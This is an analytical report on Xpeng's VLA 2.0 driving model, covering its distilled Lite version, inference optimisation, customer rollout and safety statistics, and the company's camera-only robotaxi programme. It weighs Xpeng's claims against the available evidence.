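One success that *X-Foresight* describes is less reassuring. A car approaches a red light at night, and the light turns green before the car arrives. The standard model plans to stop, while X-Foresight plans to drive on, as the human driver did. The scoring favours driving on because it matches the recording. But the light could have stayed red, so a car that plans like this must be ready to brake until it sees green.

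Xpeng also names a third world model, WorldGPT, which it uses with the other two to improve VLA 2.0's predictions. *2026小鹏科技日启幕* (王, 2026) reports this but does not describe how WorldGPT works.

### The claim of recursive self-evolution

Xpeng says AI agents have run VLA 2.0's training in a closed loop since version 6.4.0, making training 10 to 12 times faster. It also says the new version is capable of "recursive self-evolution" and can distil itself. 东方财富网 adds that the same methods sped up work on the version for Orin-X.

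Many of the parts for such a loop exist. Xpeng's software sorts clips into nearly 200 kinds of situation. In XCoT-VLA, AI models and fixed rules labelled about 94% of the training examples, and people labelled the other 200,000. X-World can test a new model without driving it on a road. An agent could use these tools together to find a situation the model handles badly, collect or generate similar clips, start a training run, test the result and decide what to try next.

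But neither 东方财富网 nor 王 reports which of these steps the agents perform, when a person has to approve their decisions, or which earlier process Xpeng used as the baseline. If "training speed" means the speed of the calculations, a tenfold gain would be extraordinary. Ding, Zheng and colleagues found that attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, was the main bottleneck in training X-Foresight, yet replacing the attention software made each training step only 1.6 times as fast.

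The claim is easier to believe if it refers to the time between one version and the next. Suppose a version takes 30 days. The training run takes three, and people spend the other 27 preparing data, studying results and choosing the next experiment. If agents did the people's work instantly, the cycle would be ten times faster, even though the training run would still take three days.

Recursive self-improvement usually means that an AI system helps build a better successor, which then helps build a better one still. VLA 2.0 drives cars and doesn't write training software, so improving it doesn't by itself improve the agents. The loop would be recursive if the agents improved too, or if each driving model produced better training material for the next. In that case, the time between versions should keep shrinking. A single jump of 10 to 12 times is equally consistent with ordinary automation.

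A closed loop can also produce misleading scores. If agents choose the data, train the model and grade it in a simulator, the scores may rise because the model has adapted to the simulator's mistakes. Xpeng needs road tests that the agents can't influence to find out whether the driving has also improved.

### TuringViT, the teacher

TuringViT is the visual encoder in VLA 2.0, the cabin assistant and Iron's main model. Its size and training data can differ between products, so the products share a design and training method but not necessarily weights.

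An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most such encoders, compares every visual token with every other, so doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many tokens and 16 times as many comparisons. TuringViT avoids most of this extra work by changing the order in which attention multiplies three grids of numbers, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. The ordinary method multiplies Q by K first, which for N tokens gives an N × N grid. TuringViT multiplies K by V first, which gives a grid whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so four times the tokens means about four times the work. The new order blurs some detail, so every sixth layer still compares all pairs.

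*TuringViT* reports that Xpeng trained the encoder on 850 million pairs of images and captions, against 10 billion for SigLIP2, a widely used encoder from Google. TuringViT averaged 83.6% over six image-recognition tests and SigLIP2 averaged 83.4%, though SigLIP2 scored higher on three of them. These figures overstate the saving in data, because Xpeng first trained TuringViT to imitate another existing encoder and used other AI models to write new captions for the images. In a trial with 25 million images, better captions raised the average score from 49% to 61%, and training on images of different sizes raised it to 73.5%.

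### VLA 2.0 Lite, the student

VLA 2.0 Lite belongs to TuringPAI, a family of small models. Its base has about 650 million parameters, of which 156 million are in the visual encoder and most of the rest are in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model from Alibaba. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 0.65 GB, which an Orin-X chip can read in about 3 milliseconds. Reading weights from memory slows large models but hardly affects this one, so the difficulty is the amount of arithmetic needed to process so many images.

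Xpeng uses distillation to partly make up for the model's smaller size. Ordinary training examples contain only the correct answer, but a teacher model also supplies the probability it gave to each alternative, so the student learns which wrong answers are nearly right and which are far off. In *TuringPAI*, the teacher is a larger vision-language model built on TuringViT. 东方财富网 reports that Xpeng also uses its flagship driving model as a teacher.

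The student's encoder combines convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to pick out features such as edges, and condense each square of 32 × 32 pixels into one token. Ordinary encoders often use 16 × 16 squares, which produce four times as many tokens. The transformer layers then relate the squares to one another, for example one showing a pedestrian to one showing the road.

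A second technique, multi-scale latent queries, reduces the number of tokens the language model has to process. A query is a token that gathers information from other tokens. The encoder creates coarse queries for large areas of the latest image and fine ones for small areas, and each gathers information from the last four frames. The language model receives only these queries. For a 512 × 512 image, an ordinary encoder would produce 1,024 tokens, or 4,096 over four frames, while this one passes on about 77.

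In Xpeng's tests, the queries reduced accuracy only slightly. Average position errors stayed within 1.2% of those of the same model without queries, and the share of frames with a predicted collision rose only from 0.258% to 0.263%. Scores for individual driving faults changed more, getting 6% worse for jerky acceleration and 11% worse for changing lanes without a gap, but 7% better for taking the wrong route.

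These figures compare two small models, so they do not show how much worse, if at all, Lite drives than the full VLA 2.0. They also exclude any loss from converting the model to the lower-precision form that runs in the car, because Xpeng ran the tests in PyTorch, the software it uses to develop models.

Another way to save work is to discard visual tokens. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes how FastDriveVLA does this for driving. In training, it reconstructs foreground and background, so it learns to distinguish important objects from scenery. Halving the tokens halves most of the work and removes three quarters of the comparisons in ordinary attention. Discarding more tokens also raises the risk of losing something important, because the model can't recover a token once it's gone. A child half hidden behind a parked car may occupy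 a single patch that looks like background. Latent queries reduce this risk, since every patch can still contribute to the summary.

### One starting point for cars and robot arms

The TuringPAI base also gives the clearest sign so far that Xpeng's machines can share weights, because a robot version starts from the same weights as the driving version. Xpeng added a part that produces arm movements and trained it on about 500 hours of robot recordings, then on demonstrations of the test tasks. The robot version succeeded in 1,936 of 2,000 trials (96.8%) on LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms. This is practically the same as the published result for π0.5, a well-known robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence. On an Orin-X, the main stages of Xpeng's model took 168 milliseconds, compared with 422 for π0.5.

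This does not show that training on road scenes helps a robot. The base had already been trained on robot scenes too, and *TuringPAI* does not compare it with a base trained without road scenes. On RoboSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning for robots, the base scored 30, against 40 for InternVL3-1B, an open model of similar size.

### Making the arithmetic faster

XNRT is Xpeng's inference engine, the software that runs a finished model on a chip. It gets part of its speed from mixed precision, which means storing different numbers in different formats. Most multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers from -127 to 127, while a few sensitive steps use 32-bit numbers.

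Converting values to 8 bits requires a scale, and a poorly chosen one loses information. If one scale covers all the tokens and the largest value is 127, each step is 1 and a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. XNRT gives each token its own scale, so in a token whose largest value is 1.27, each step is 0.01 and 0.3 is stored as 30 steps. Xpeng also simulates this rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it.

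XNRT also saves time with operator fusion. A chip normally performs one operation, writes the result to memory and reads it back for the next. Fusion joins several operations so that the intermediate results stay on the chip.

Xpeng compared XNRT with TensorRT, Nvidia's own inference software, on one Orin-X chip. All four runs used the base of VLA 2.0 Lite. A similarity of 1 means the output matches that of the original 32-bit model.

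| Software and number formats | Time (ms) | Similarity to original output |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, 32-bit | 343.9 | 1.000 |
| TensorRT, 32-bit and 8-bit | 257.3 | 0.968 |
| TensorRT, 16-bit (FP16) | 180.5 | 0.679 |
| XNRT, 16-bit (BF16) and 8-bit | 69.8 | 0.998 |

The FP16 run was fast, but its output was too wrong to use, possibly because FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000. BF16 also has 16 bits but covers a far wider range, with fewer digits of precision.

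XNRT was 4.9 times as fast as the 32-bit run and 3.7 times as fast as TensorRT with 8-bit numbers. The second comparison is fairer but still favours XNRT somewhat, because TensorRT handled the steps outside the 8-bit multiplications mostly in 32 bits, and Xpeng used version 8.6, from 2023. A newer version with BF16 might have narrowed the gap.

The 69.8 milliseconds are within the 83 available for each path when planning 12 times a second, but they exclude image preparation, the convolutional layers and the final step that draws the path. Some of these steps can overlap with work on other frames, and Xpeng reports that the complete model reaches 12 paths a second in a car. However, the delay between a camera image and the path based on it may be longer than 83 milliseconds.

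### Where a 40-fold gain could come from

Xpeng advertises a much larger gain in inference performance on Orin, of up to 40 times. Sia reports this figure from the company's WeChat account without giving a baseline. It does not appear in *TuringPAI*, where the largest gain from XNRT is 4.9 times.

The two can be reconciled if the baseline was a different model. According to Sia's article, an ordinary vision-language model with billions of parameters takes several seconds on an Orin-X. Forty times 69.8 milliseconds is 2.8 seconds, which would fit. If so, XNRT made inference about four or five times faster, and the smaller model with fewer tokens made it another eight to eleven times faster.

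Both savings are real, but XNRT's gain of about four times is the better measure of Xpeng's engineering, because faster software gives a driver nearly the same output sooner. A model with a fraction of the parameters has less capacity, and the 40-fold speedup doesn't show how much of the larger model's skill it kept.

### What the move to Orin-X implies

Xpeng used its own software to make the same model run 3.7 times as fast on an Nvidia chip. That gain is larger than the 2.95-fold difference in peak ratings between Turing and Orin-X. Some of the benefit of vertical integration therefore comes from having people who can change the model, the number formats and the low-level code together, even if they didn't design the chip.

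Much of the work also relies on other companies' products, including Alibaba's language and video models and Nvidia's training chips. *TuringViT* states that its method doesn't depend on Xpeng's hardware. Every inference time in these papers was measured on an Nvidia Orin-X, H100 or desktop graphics card, so the papers don't show how much faster the same model would run on Turing.

Turing gives Xpeng room for a larger model than Lite, which runs on only one of the two Orin-X chips in an older car. Nvidia's Thor would too, so the case for Turing depends on how much better Xpeng's engineers can do on their own chip than they would have done on Thor.

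## Running the model in customers' cars

Xpeng began sending VLA 2.0 to customers on 19 March 2026, about ten days after it opened test drives at 732 shops. Gasgoo's *Behind the 22 Questions* (2026) reports that the most expensive versions of the P7, G7 and X9 received it first, and other cars with two or three Turing chips followed in April. Owners of the cheaper Max versions had to wait for the distilled model, VLA 2.0 Lite.

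In September Xpeng released a larger version of the full model, with 3.5 times as many parameters in the car. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0 Lite* (2026), the model retains 30 seconds of data about the road around the car. That should help it allow for a cyclist who has disappeared behind a bus, for example. It also predicts other road users' movements up to six seconds ahead. 孙 (2026) reported in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* that this was the first use of X-Foresight in customers' cars. The list of Nvidia-based cars due in December comes from IT之家's *小鹏第二代VLA Lite蒸馏版12月开启双Orin-X车型首批推送* (2026).

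| Date | Cars | Model |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 March 2026 | P7, G7 and X9 Ultra | VLA 2.0 |
| April 2026 | 2026 P7+, G6 and G9, and extended-range G7, in Ultra or Ultra SE form | VLA 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Ultra and Ultra SE cars | Larger VLA 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Max cars with one Turing chip, starting with the G9L | Lite |
| December 2026 (planned) | 2024 P7+ Max, Mona M03 Max, and 2025 G6, G7, G9 and X9 Max, all with two Orin-X chips | Lite |
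| First quarter of 2027 (planned) | Remaining cars with two Orin-X chips | Lite |

He Xiaopeng describes the Ultra as built for Level 4 and the Max as driver assistance for motorways and main city roads. For now, the driver has to supervise the system in both. XPENG (2026) stated at the March launch event that VLA 2.0 "remains a supervised intelligent driving system".

According to IT之家, He Xiaopeng also promises that the version for Max cars, which use two of Nvidia's older Orin-X chips, will drive as well as the version for a single Xpeng Turing chip.

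### How much drivers use it

In the first month after the launch, assisted driving accounted for more than half of the distance covered, according to 东方财富网. Measuring by distance gives a lot of weight to motorway driving. For example, if a driver uses assistance for 600 kilometres on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, then drives 500 kilometres by hand in a city at 25 kilometres an hour, the assisted share is 55% of the distance but only 23% of the time (6 of 26 hours).

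The first users had also paid for the top versions and had a new feature to try. In November, The Daily Car News' *Xpeng says Chinese drivers use its NGP assistance system for over half* (2026) again put the share at more than half. Drivers may have kept up the habit, or Xpeng may have repeated the first-month figure.

Xpeng reports that in Max cars with one Turing chip running Lite, NGP's share of city distance rose 30% over about two months. Over the same period, the average city distance per car with NGP rose 25%, and takeovers per 100 kilometres on small roads fell 28%.

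The 30% is probably a relative increase, for example from 40% of a driver's city distance to 52%. The first two figures would then be consistent, implying that total city driving per car fell by about 4% (1.25 ÷ 1.30 = 0.96), so people used NGP for more of their usual driving and did not just drive more.

The takeover figure is harder to interpret, because a 28% fall could be from ten takeovers to about seven or from one to 0.7. Drivers take over to prevent a crash, but also because they are impatient or want to stop at a shop. A driver who trusts the system may also watch the road less closely and miss a moment when they should take over, which would lower the count while making the car more dangerous.

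news18a's *XPeng Launches Second-Gen VLA ADAS, Full Rollout Starting End of March* gives Xpeng's launch figures for the full model as a 99% reduction in hard braking and a 60% reduction in safety-related takeovers. Passengers notice the braking more, but the takeover figure is the better guide to safety because hard braking is sometimes the right response.

### The 13.93% fall in insurance claims

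Xpeng says the accident claim rate for Xpeng-brand cars has fallen 13.93% since it began releasing VLA 2.0. Insurance claims are in principle better evidence than takeovers, because they record damage and people outside the driving team count them. But 东方财富网 gives neither the two rates nor the periods they cover, and the figure covers the whole brand, including cars that have not received the model.

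VLA 2.0 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in claims. Suppose a quarter of the insured cars had the model, it drove half of their distance, and accidents were equally likely on every kilometre. It would have driven an eighth of the fleet's distance, so even preventing every accident there would have cut claims by only 12.5%. If every car had the model and it still drove half the distance, it would have needed to prevent 28% of the accidents on the distance it drove, which is much more plausible. The model could also prevent some accidents while a person is driving, such as by improving automatic braking.

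Several other changes could have lowered the rate:

- **New models.** The GX, which went on sale in 2026, made up almost 20% of deliveries in the third quarter, according to 孙 (2026), in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*. Newer cars may have better emergency braking and parking cameras, whatever model drives them.
- **Drivers.** People who buy a large family SUV probably drive differently from those who buy a cheap first car.
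- **Seasons.** The release began in March, so a comparison with the preceding months would set spring and summer against winter.
- **Distance and claiming habits.** The rate falls if people drive less, or if they pay for small repairs themselves to keep an insurance discount.

The growth in Xpeng's sales during the year could also have hidden a benefit, because people who are still getting used to a car may have more accidents in it.

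Xpeng could settle much of this with its own update schedule. Some cars with two Orin-X chips will receive Lite in December and the rest in the first quarter of 2027. Before the second group is updated, the company could compare how claims per million kilometres changed in each group after the first group's update. If claims fell from ten to eight in the updated cars and from ten to nine in the others, Lite would account for a fall of about one, and the season or something else for the rest. The comparison would be stronger if Xpeng chose at random which cars of the same model to update first.

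The fleet is probably large enough to show a 10% change in claims clearly within three months. If one car in five has a claim each year, 50,000 cars would have about 2,500 claims in that time. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 50, or 2%.

### Using the model while a person drives

Xpeng is also starting to use VLA 2.0 when the driver has not switched on NGP. When a driver lifts off the accelerator in an electric car, regenerative braking can slow the car by using the motor as a generator, which returns energy to the battery. Drivers usually choose a fixed strength for this braking. A strong setting suits a traffic jam but slows the car too much on an open road, while a weak one means the driver has to use the brake pedal more.

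Adaptive deceleration varies how strongly the car slows according to the road ahead. The car can coast if the road is clear and slow more firmly if there is a queue. In the Turing architecture, System 1 interprets the traffic and System 0 turns that interpretation into a command for the motor. The function will reach its first cars in December 2026, followed by other Turing cars and more Orin-X cars.

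This is risky because drivers learn how quickly their car slows when they lift off the accelerator, and that will now vary. If the model fails to detect a queue of traffic and lets the car roll, the driver has to notice and brake.

Monika reports that Xpeng measured a 12.4% gain in range in congested city traffic, compared with driving with regenerative braking switched off. Many drivers already use regenerative braking, so the function would probably gain them less. Suppose a car travels 400 kilometres with regeneration off and 440 with an ordinary fixed setting. A 12.4% gain would take it to about 450 kilometres, only 10 more than with the fixed setting.

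Ordinary regenerative braking alone could produce a gain of this size. A two-tonne car moving at 50 kilometres an hour has about 0.054 kWh of kinetic energy. If it stops once every kilometre, it loses 5.4 kWh per 100 kilometres, out of perhaps 15 kWh consumed. Recovering half of that loss would increase the range by about a fifth. Xpeng would have to test adaptive deceleration against the best fixed setting to show what the model adds.

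### Road tests by journalists

Journalists' road tests have been favourable, but the most detailed was part of a trip that Xpeng hosted. The Gadgeteer's *Four Days Inside Xpeng* (2026) describes a roughly hour-long trip through Beijing in a P7 in April 2026. The reporter, who had tested automated cars for about ten years, drove only to leave and re-enter the car park. In between, the car made a left turn on a road without lane markings, went around traffic cones and waited at a crossing full of pedestrians and scooters.

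The drive shows that VLA 2.0 can handle these situations, but an hour is too short to show how often it fails. At 25 kilometres an hour, the car would have covered about 25 kilometres. A system that needed a takeover every 50 kilometres on average would complete a drive of that length without a takeover about 60% of the time.

The Gadgeteer also describes a much longer drive, in which Chinese journalists took a G7 about 5,300 kilometres from western China to Shanghai through snow, fog and sandstorms. The car drove itself for more than 99.9% of the way. The journalists could still have driven up to 5.3 kilometres, either in a single stretch or in about 50 takeovers of 100 metres each. The longest stretch without a takeover was 1,330 kilometres, which is more informative than the percentage, though it would be more impressive in a city than on a motorway.

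An incident on 8 March 2026 shows why drivers still need to supervise VLA 2.0. Four children lay down across a road, pretending to be a speed bump. VLA 2.0 began to slow the car before the driver took over. Xpeng's team told the visiting journalists that it could not guarantee the car would have stopped by itself.

### Comparisons with Tesla and other rivals

At AI Day in November 2025, He Xiaopeng presented a comparison with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also requires a supervising driver. KMJournal reports that Tesla's car needed seven takeovers in 54 minutes and Xpeng's needed one in 49. If the two systems were equally good and each takeover was independent of the others, a result at least this favourable to Xpeng would occur by chance about one time in 20.

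The test conditions weaken the result more than chance does. A competitor reported the result, which came from a single pair of drives, and testing on Chinese roads favours a company that trains mainly on them. The driver also decides what counts as a reason to take over. Both companies have since released new software, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. In April 2026 Xpeng showed journalists another comparison, on narrow Chinese streets, and described it as a snapshot because Tesla already had a newer version.

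Xpeng's claim to be "5 times ahead" of the industry has similar limits. Xpeng's Liu Xianming said in March that it came from internal tests on the same roads at the same times. He said competitors averaged four to six more takeovers than Xpeng, according to Gasgoo. Five more takeovers would be five times as many only if Xpeng averaged a little over one.

### Recalls and the new Chinese standard

In July 2026 Xpeng announced a recall of 33,473 X9 cars because their front air springs could slowly leak and, in extreme cases, affect handling, according to 第一财经's *肇庆小鹏新能源投资有限公司召回部分小鹏X9汽车* (2026). This was a manufacturing fault, not a mistake by the driving model, but the model's commands only work as intended if the suspension works. In August Xpeng announced a recall of some G6, P7+ and X9 cars, according to 东方财富网's *肇庆小鹏新能源投资有限公司召回部分小鹏G6、P7+、X9汽车* (2026).

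China's mandatory safety standard for supervised driving, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the traffic. It sets separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation assistance, the category that fits NGP. Carmakers will have to pass track tests, road tests and document checks. They will also have to record data, monitor the driver and teach customers how to use the system, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026).

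The standard should make carmakers' claims easier to compare, since every system in a category faces the same tests, but it will not rank the systems that pass. Track tests also cover only the situations that their designers thought of, which are unlikely to include children lying in the road.

### Taking the model to Europe

European countries apply a 2024 United Nations regulation, UN R171, to these systems. The Chinese standard is similar but goes into more detail on driver monitoring and where a system may operate. It also adds track tests. A car that satisfies the Chinese rules therefore still needs approval abroad. XPENG tells British customers that it will switch on VLA 2.0's functions in each market once regulators allow them.

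Xpeng has tested the model in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026). Before the road tests, its engineers used the X-World simulator to imitate German roads. They expect skills such as judging gaps and spotting hazards to carry over from China, so the model would mainly have to learn local rules.

In November, Xpeng began offering the public test rides with NGP at its Paris shop. 孙 reports that Brian Gu, the company's vice chairman and co-president, called the European programme its first large public test there and hopes for approval and first deliveries in the first half of 2027. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor 东方财富网 reports how often the drivers had to take over. A low takeover rate after little European training would be good evidence that the model generalises, and Xpeng would have reason to publish it when it applies for approval.

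Many cars outside China may not be able to run the full model. In Australia, where Xpeng plans to release it in 2027, only the upcoming L03 Ultra has the necessary hardware, according to The Daily Car News.

### What the cars provide for the robotaxi and Iron

Cars give Xpeng a large and growing market for its chip. 黄 (2026) reported in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* that the company delivered 118,390 cars in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to deliver between 169,000 and 174,000 in the fourth. If each car has at least one Turing chip, fourth-quarter deliveries will require at least 56,000 chips a month. Iron would need another 3,000 a month at its planned production capacity, or about 5% more.

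The cars also supply more driving data than Xpeng can use. If those delivered in the third quarter each drove for an hour a day, they would produce the 280,000 hours of recordings behind X-Foresight in less than two and a half days. More hours of ordinary driving therefore add little, but a large fleet also encounters more rare events. If each of these cars drove 30 kilometres a day, together they would cover about 3.6 million kilometres daily, and something that happens once in a million kilometres would occur three or four times a day. Nearly all such events can help train the robotaxi, and some, such as a pedestrian changing direction, can also help train Iron.

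The driving model should also bring in subscription income from the second quarter of 2027. Owners of compatible cars currently get the software without a separate charge, though they pay more for a car with extra chips. 王 reports that Xpeng will offer subscriptions to new buyers worldwide, and that anyone who orders before the service starts will keep their existing rights for life. Subscription income will therefore build up slowly, because the hundreds of thousands of cars already on the road won't add to it.

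Xpeng spent 300 million yuan a month on its VLA 2.0 model for more than ten months. At an assumed subscription price of 100 yuan a month, it would need three million subscribers to cover spending at that rate. Even if every buyer subscribed, reaching that number would take about four and a half years of deliveries at the pace expected for the fourth quarter.

He Xiaopeng expects customers to pay readily once their own cars can drive at Level 4. Current usage is weak evidence for that, because people use a free feature more than one they have to pay for. The first subscription figures may also be misleading, because buyers have a reason to order before the deadline. Xpeng could see a rush of orders in early 2027 and unusually few new customers when the service begins.

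## Removing the driver from the robotaxi

In a car with NGP, the driver is the backup for almost everything. If the computer crashes, mud covers a camera or the model makes an error at a junction, the driver steers or brakes. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to detect such faults itself, keep enough of its systems working to stop somewhere safe, and get help from people elsewhere if it can't continue. Xpeng also needs much stronger evidence that the car is safe before putting it on the road.

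### Backups for steering, braking and computing

A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about eight seconds and 70 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at two metres per second squared. Something has to steer and watch the road during that time, so if a robotaxi's main computer fails, a second one has to take over within a fraction of a second. The second computer needs its own power supply, camera images and connection to the brakes and steering.

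The robotaxi has two duplicate hardware systems, each able to take over if the other fails, according to TechNode. Electrek's *XPeng (XPEV) rolls first mass-produced robotaxi off the line, a China first* describes a six-layer safety architecture that the robotaxi shares with the family version of the GX. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, lists duplicate systems for perception, steering, braking, communications, energy and computing. The list has as many items as the architecture has layers, but it needs confirmation from Xpeng.

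The GX's steering depends on its backup more than most cars' steering does. Its steer-by-wire system, made by Bosch, uses electric motors to turn the front wheels, and no shaft connects those wheels to the steering wheel. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, a driver can still turn the wheels through the shaft, with some effort. In a GX, neither a driver nor a computer can turn them unless part of the electrical system still works. Private buyers therefore need this backup as much as robotaxi passengers do, and they help pay for it. Xpeng delivered more than 20,000 GXs in the third quarter of 2026, according to 黄.

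Duplicate hardware works best against faults that occur independently. If two computers each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of faults hit both computers at once, for example because of an error in shared software, the car will lose both about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. A second copy of VLA 2.0 would also misread a confusing junction the same way as the first. A backup with different, simpler software that only has to stop the car would avoid some of these shared errors. Neither TechNode nor Electrek reports what software Xpeng's backup runs.

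### What the four chips are for

Xpeng has not disclosed how it divides the work among the robotaxi's four Turing chips. The simplest arrangement would be two chips for each set of hardware. Each set would then have 1,500 TOPS, as much as the G7 Ultra uses for driving. Alternatively, the backup might need only one chip, which would leave three for normal driving.

Some of the computing power will go to a planning model called VLT, which interprets a scene and plans several steps ahead. Xpeng will put VLT in the robotaxi first and in private cars later, according to 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026). This order makes sense because a robotaxi, unlike a private car, has no driver to decide what to do. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, the robotaxi has to work out for itself whether to wait, reverse or ask for help.

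XPENG puts the system's response time at under 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 1.3 metres. A human driver typically needs a second or more to react to something unexpected. XPENG's figure covers how fast a working system responds to the road, not how long it takes to detect a failed computer and switch to the other one, which matters more in a car without a driver.

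### Help from a distance

According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026), He Xiaopeng told investors that by August 2026 Xpeng had finished a platform that lets staff intervene over the internet. Remote staff can advise a car while its own computer keeps driving, for instance by confirming that it may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or they can steer and brake over a video link. The Chinese term for Xpeng's platform means "cloud takeover", which suggests remote driving but doesn't rule out advice.

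Neither method can prevent an imminent collision. If the video link adds 0.2 seconds and the operator needs one second to react, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 17 metres before it begins to brake. Remote help is for cars that have already stopped or slowed down, so the car must still detect problems itself.

The number of cars each operator can look after will largely determine whether removing the driver saves money. If a car needs three minutes of help every two hours, one operator could in theory serve 40 cars. In practice the number would be lower, perhaps 20, because several cars will sometimes need help at once.

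In late March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan because of a shared software failure, stranding their passengers, according to The Next Web's *XPeng starts its robotaxi line in Guangzhou*. If each human operator handled 20 cars and spent three minutes on each, the last of 100 passengers would wait an hour. A duplicate computer in each car doesn't help if both computers depend on the same faulty update or online service. Stopping can also be unsafe, especially in the middle lane of a busy road. A robotaxi company can limit the damage by updating a few cars at a time and making sure each car can pull over without a connection.

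### From the first car to an empty driver's seat

Xpeng obtained a road-test permit in Guangzhou in January 2026 and set up a robotaxi business unit in March. The table lists the main steps since then and Xpeng's plans up to 2028.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | First GX-based robotaxi leaves the production line |
| June or July 2026 | Employee trials begin |
| August 2026 | Xpeng reports more than 2,000 trial orders and receives approval to test without a driver on designated roads |
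| 8 October 2026 | Service gets the name XPENG YOYO, and Xpeng announces trials for outsiders with invitation codes |
| 26 October 2026 | Xpeng announces a permit for demonstration operations throughout Guangzhou |
| 25 November 2026 | Xpeng announces passenger rides with an empty driver's seat |
| End of 2026 (planned) | Demonstration service with an empty driver's seat in some areas |
| 2027 (planned) | Rides without a safety officer, launch of the YOYO-01, and sales of the complete system to partners |
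| 2028 (planned) | Large-scale expansion, starting abroad |

周 dates the start of the employee trials to June. Other accounts give July because He Xiaopeng took the first ride of the official employee programme on about 9 July, after Xpeng had already begun internal tests, as 时代财经's *小鹏Robotaxi正式开启员工内测，何小鹏化身“一号乘客* (2026) explains. Xpeng charged employees 1 yuan per ride, mainly to test the payment system, according to Monika's *XPENG names Robotaxi service 'XPENG YOYO'* (2026). At that price, the number of orders doesn't indicate what customers would pay.

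Xpeng's October permit covers demonstration operations throughout Guangzhou, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026). The August approval for tests without a driver covered only designated roads, and the driverless service planned for the end of the year is also limited to certain areas. A passenger may therefore be able to cross Guangzhou in an XPENG YOYO, but with a safety driver for all or part of the trip.

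An empty driver's seat also doesn't mean that no employee is in the car. IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026) describes the November rides as having nobody in the driver's seat, while Xpeng aims to carry passengers without a safety officer in 2027. An employee in the front passenger seat would fit both statements. 车友歇脚处's *主驾连安全员都没有，小鹏Robotaxi坐起来真的安全吗？* (2026) reports this arrangement, but the article is AI-generated and the other accounts don't confirm this.

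Xpeng has so far kept close to its timetable. In May it aimed to operate without an on-site safety officer by "early 2027". By August, He Xiaopeng promised this only for 2027, which could be a small delay or just looser wording. The company has been less successful with its range of vehicles. In November 2025 it planned to launch three robotaxi models in 2026, according to TechNode. Electrek later described them as five-, six- and seven-seat versions, but the trials have used cars based on the GX.

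### What 2,000 trips can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common an event could be when it has not yet happened. If trips are independent and each has a probability p of a serious failure, the chance of completing n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a perfect record makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

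Suppose Xpeng's first 2,000 trips had no serious failures. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3/2,000, or about one failure in 670 trips. The true rate could be far lower, but the trips alone couldn't show that. At the upper bound, a fleet of 1,000 cars each making 20 trips a day would have 30 serious failures a day. A single failure in the 2,000 trips would raise the upper bound to about one in 420.

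A useful bound needs far more trips. If human drivers cause one injury per million kilometres and the average trip is ten kilometres, they cause one injury per 100,000 trips. Xpeng would need 300,000 trips without an injury to show, at the same level of confidence, that its robotaxi is at least as safe. At the pace of the employee trials, about 2,000 trips in two months, this would take 25 years, but a fleet of 1,000 cars making 20 trips a day each could do it in 15 days.

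The 2,000 trips are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. Xpeng received approval to test without a driver only in August, the same month it reported the total, so a safety driver was probably present on nearly all of them. Gasgoo's account of the August figure doesn't separate the trips with a safety driver from those without. A trip on which the safety driver prevented a crash would still count as a completed order. Xpeng has also changed the software since then, and employees may have taken the same few routes repeatedly. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how often safety drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

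黄 reports that in November Xpeng again put its trip total at more than 2,000, almost three months after it first announced that figure. Xpeng may have stopped counting when trials with outsiders replaced the employee programme. But because it repeated the same figure, the public total includes few, if any, of the driverless trips, which would be the most informative.

There is also little public information about accidents. In May, the OECD's *Xpeng Begins Mass Production of AI-Powered Robotaxis in China* (2026) classified the car as a potential hazard and recorded no harm, but the passenger trials had not yet begun. The company's later announcements, as Gasgoo, Monika and IT之家 report them, give no number of collisions, emergency stops or remote interventions, so they don't show whether the car has a clean record.

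Xpeng can add evidence from simulation and from privately owned Xpeng cars, which drive more in a day than the robotaxis have in a year. These sources help it find faults but cannot replace driverless trips.

### Cameras without lidar or detailed maps

Xpeng's robotaxi has no lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. It also drives without high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres. Most established robotaxi companies use both.

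爱范儿's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) argues that companies dependent on costlier hardware will find it hard to compete if an ordinary production car can drive at Level 4. Waymo and the older Chinese companies slowly converted cars by adding expensive sensors. Xpeng used hardware from an ordinary production car and went from announcing its robotaxi to receiving a demonstration permit in 11 months.

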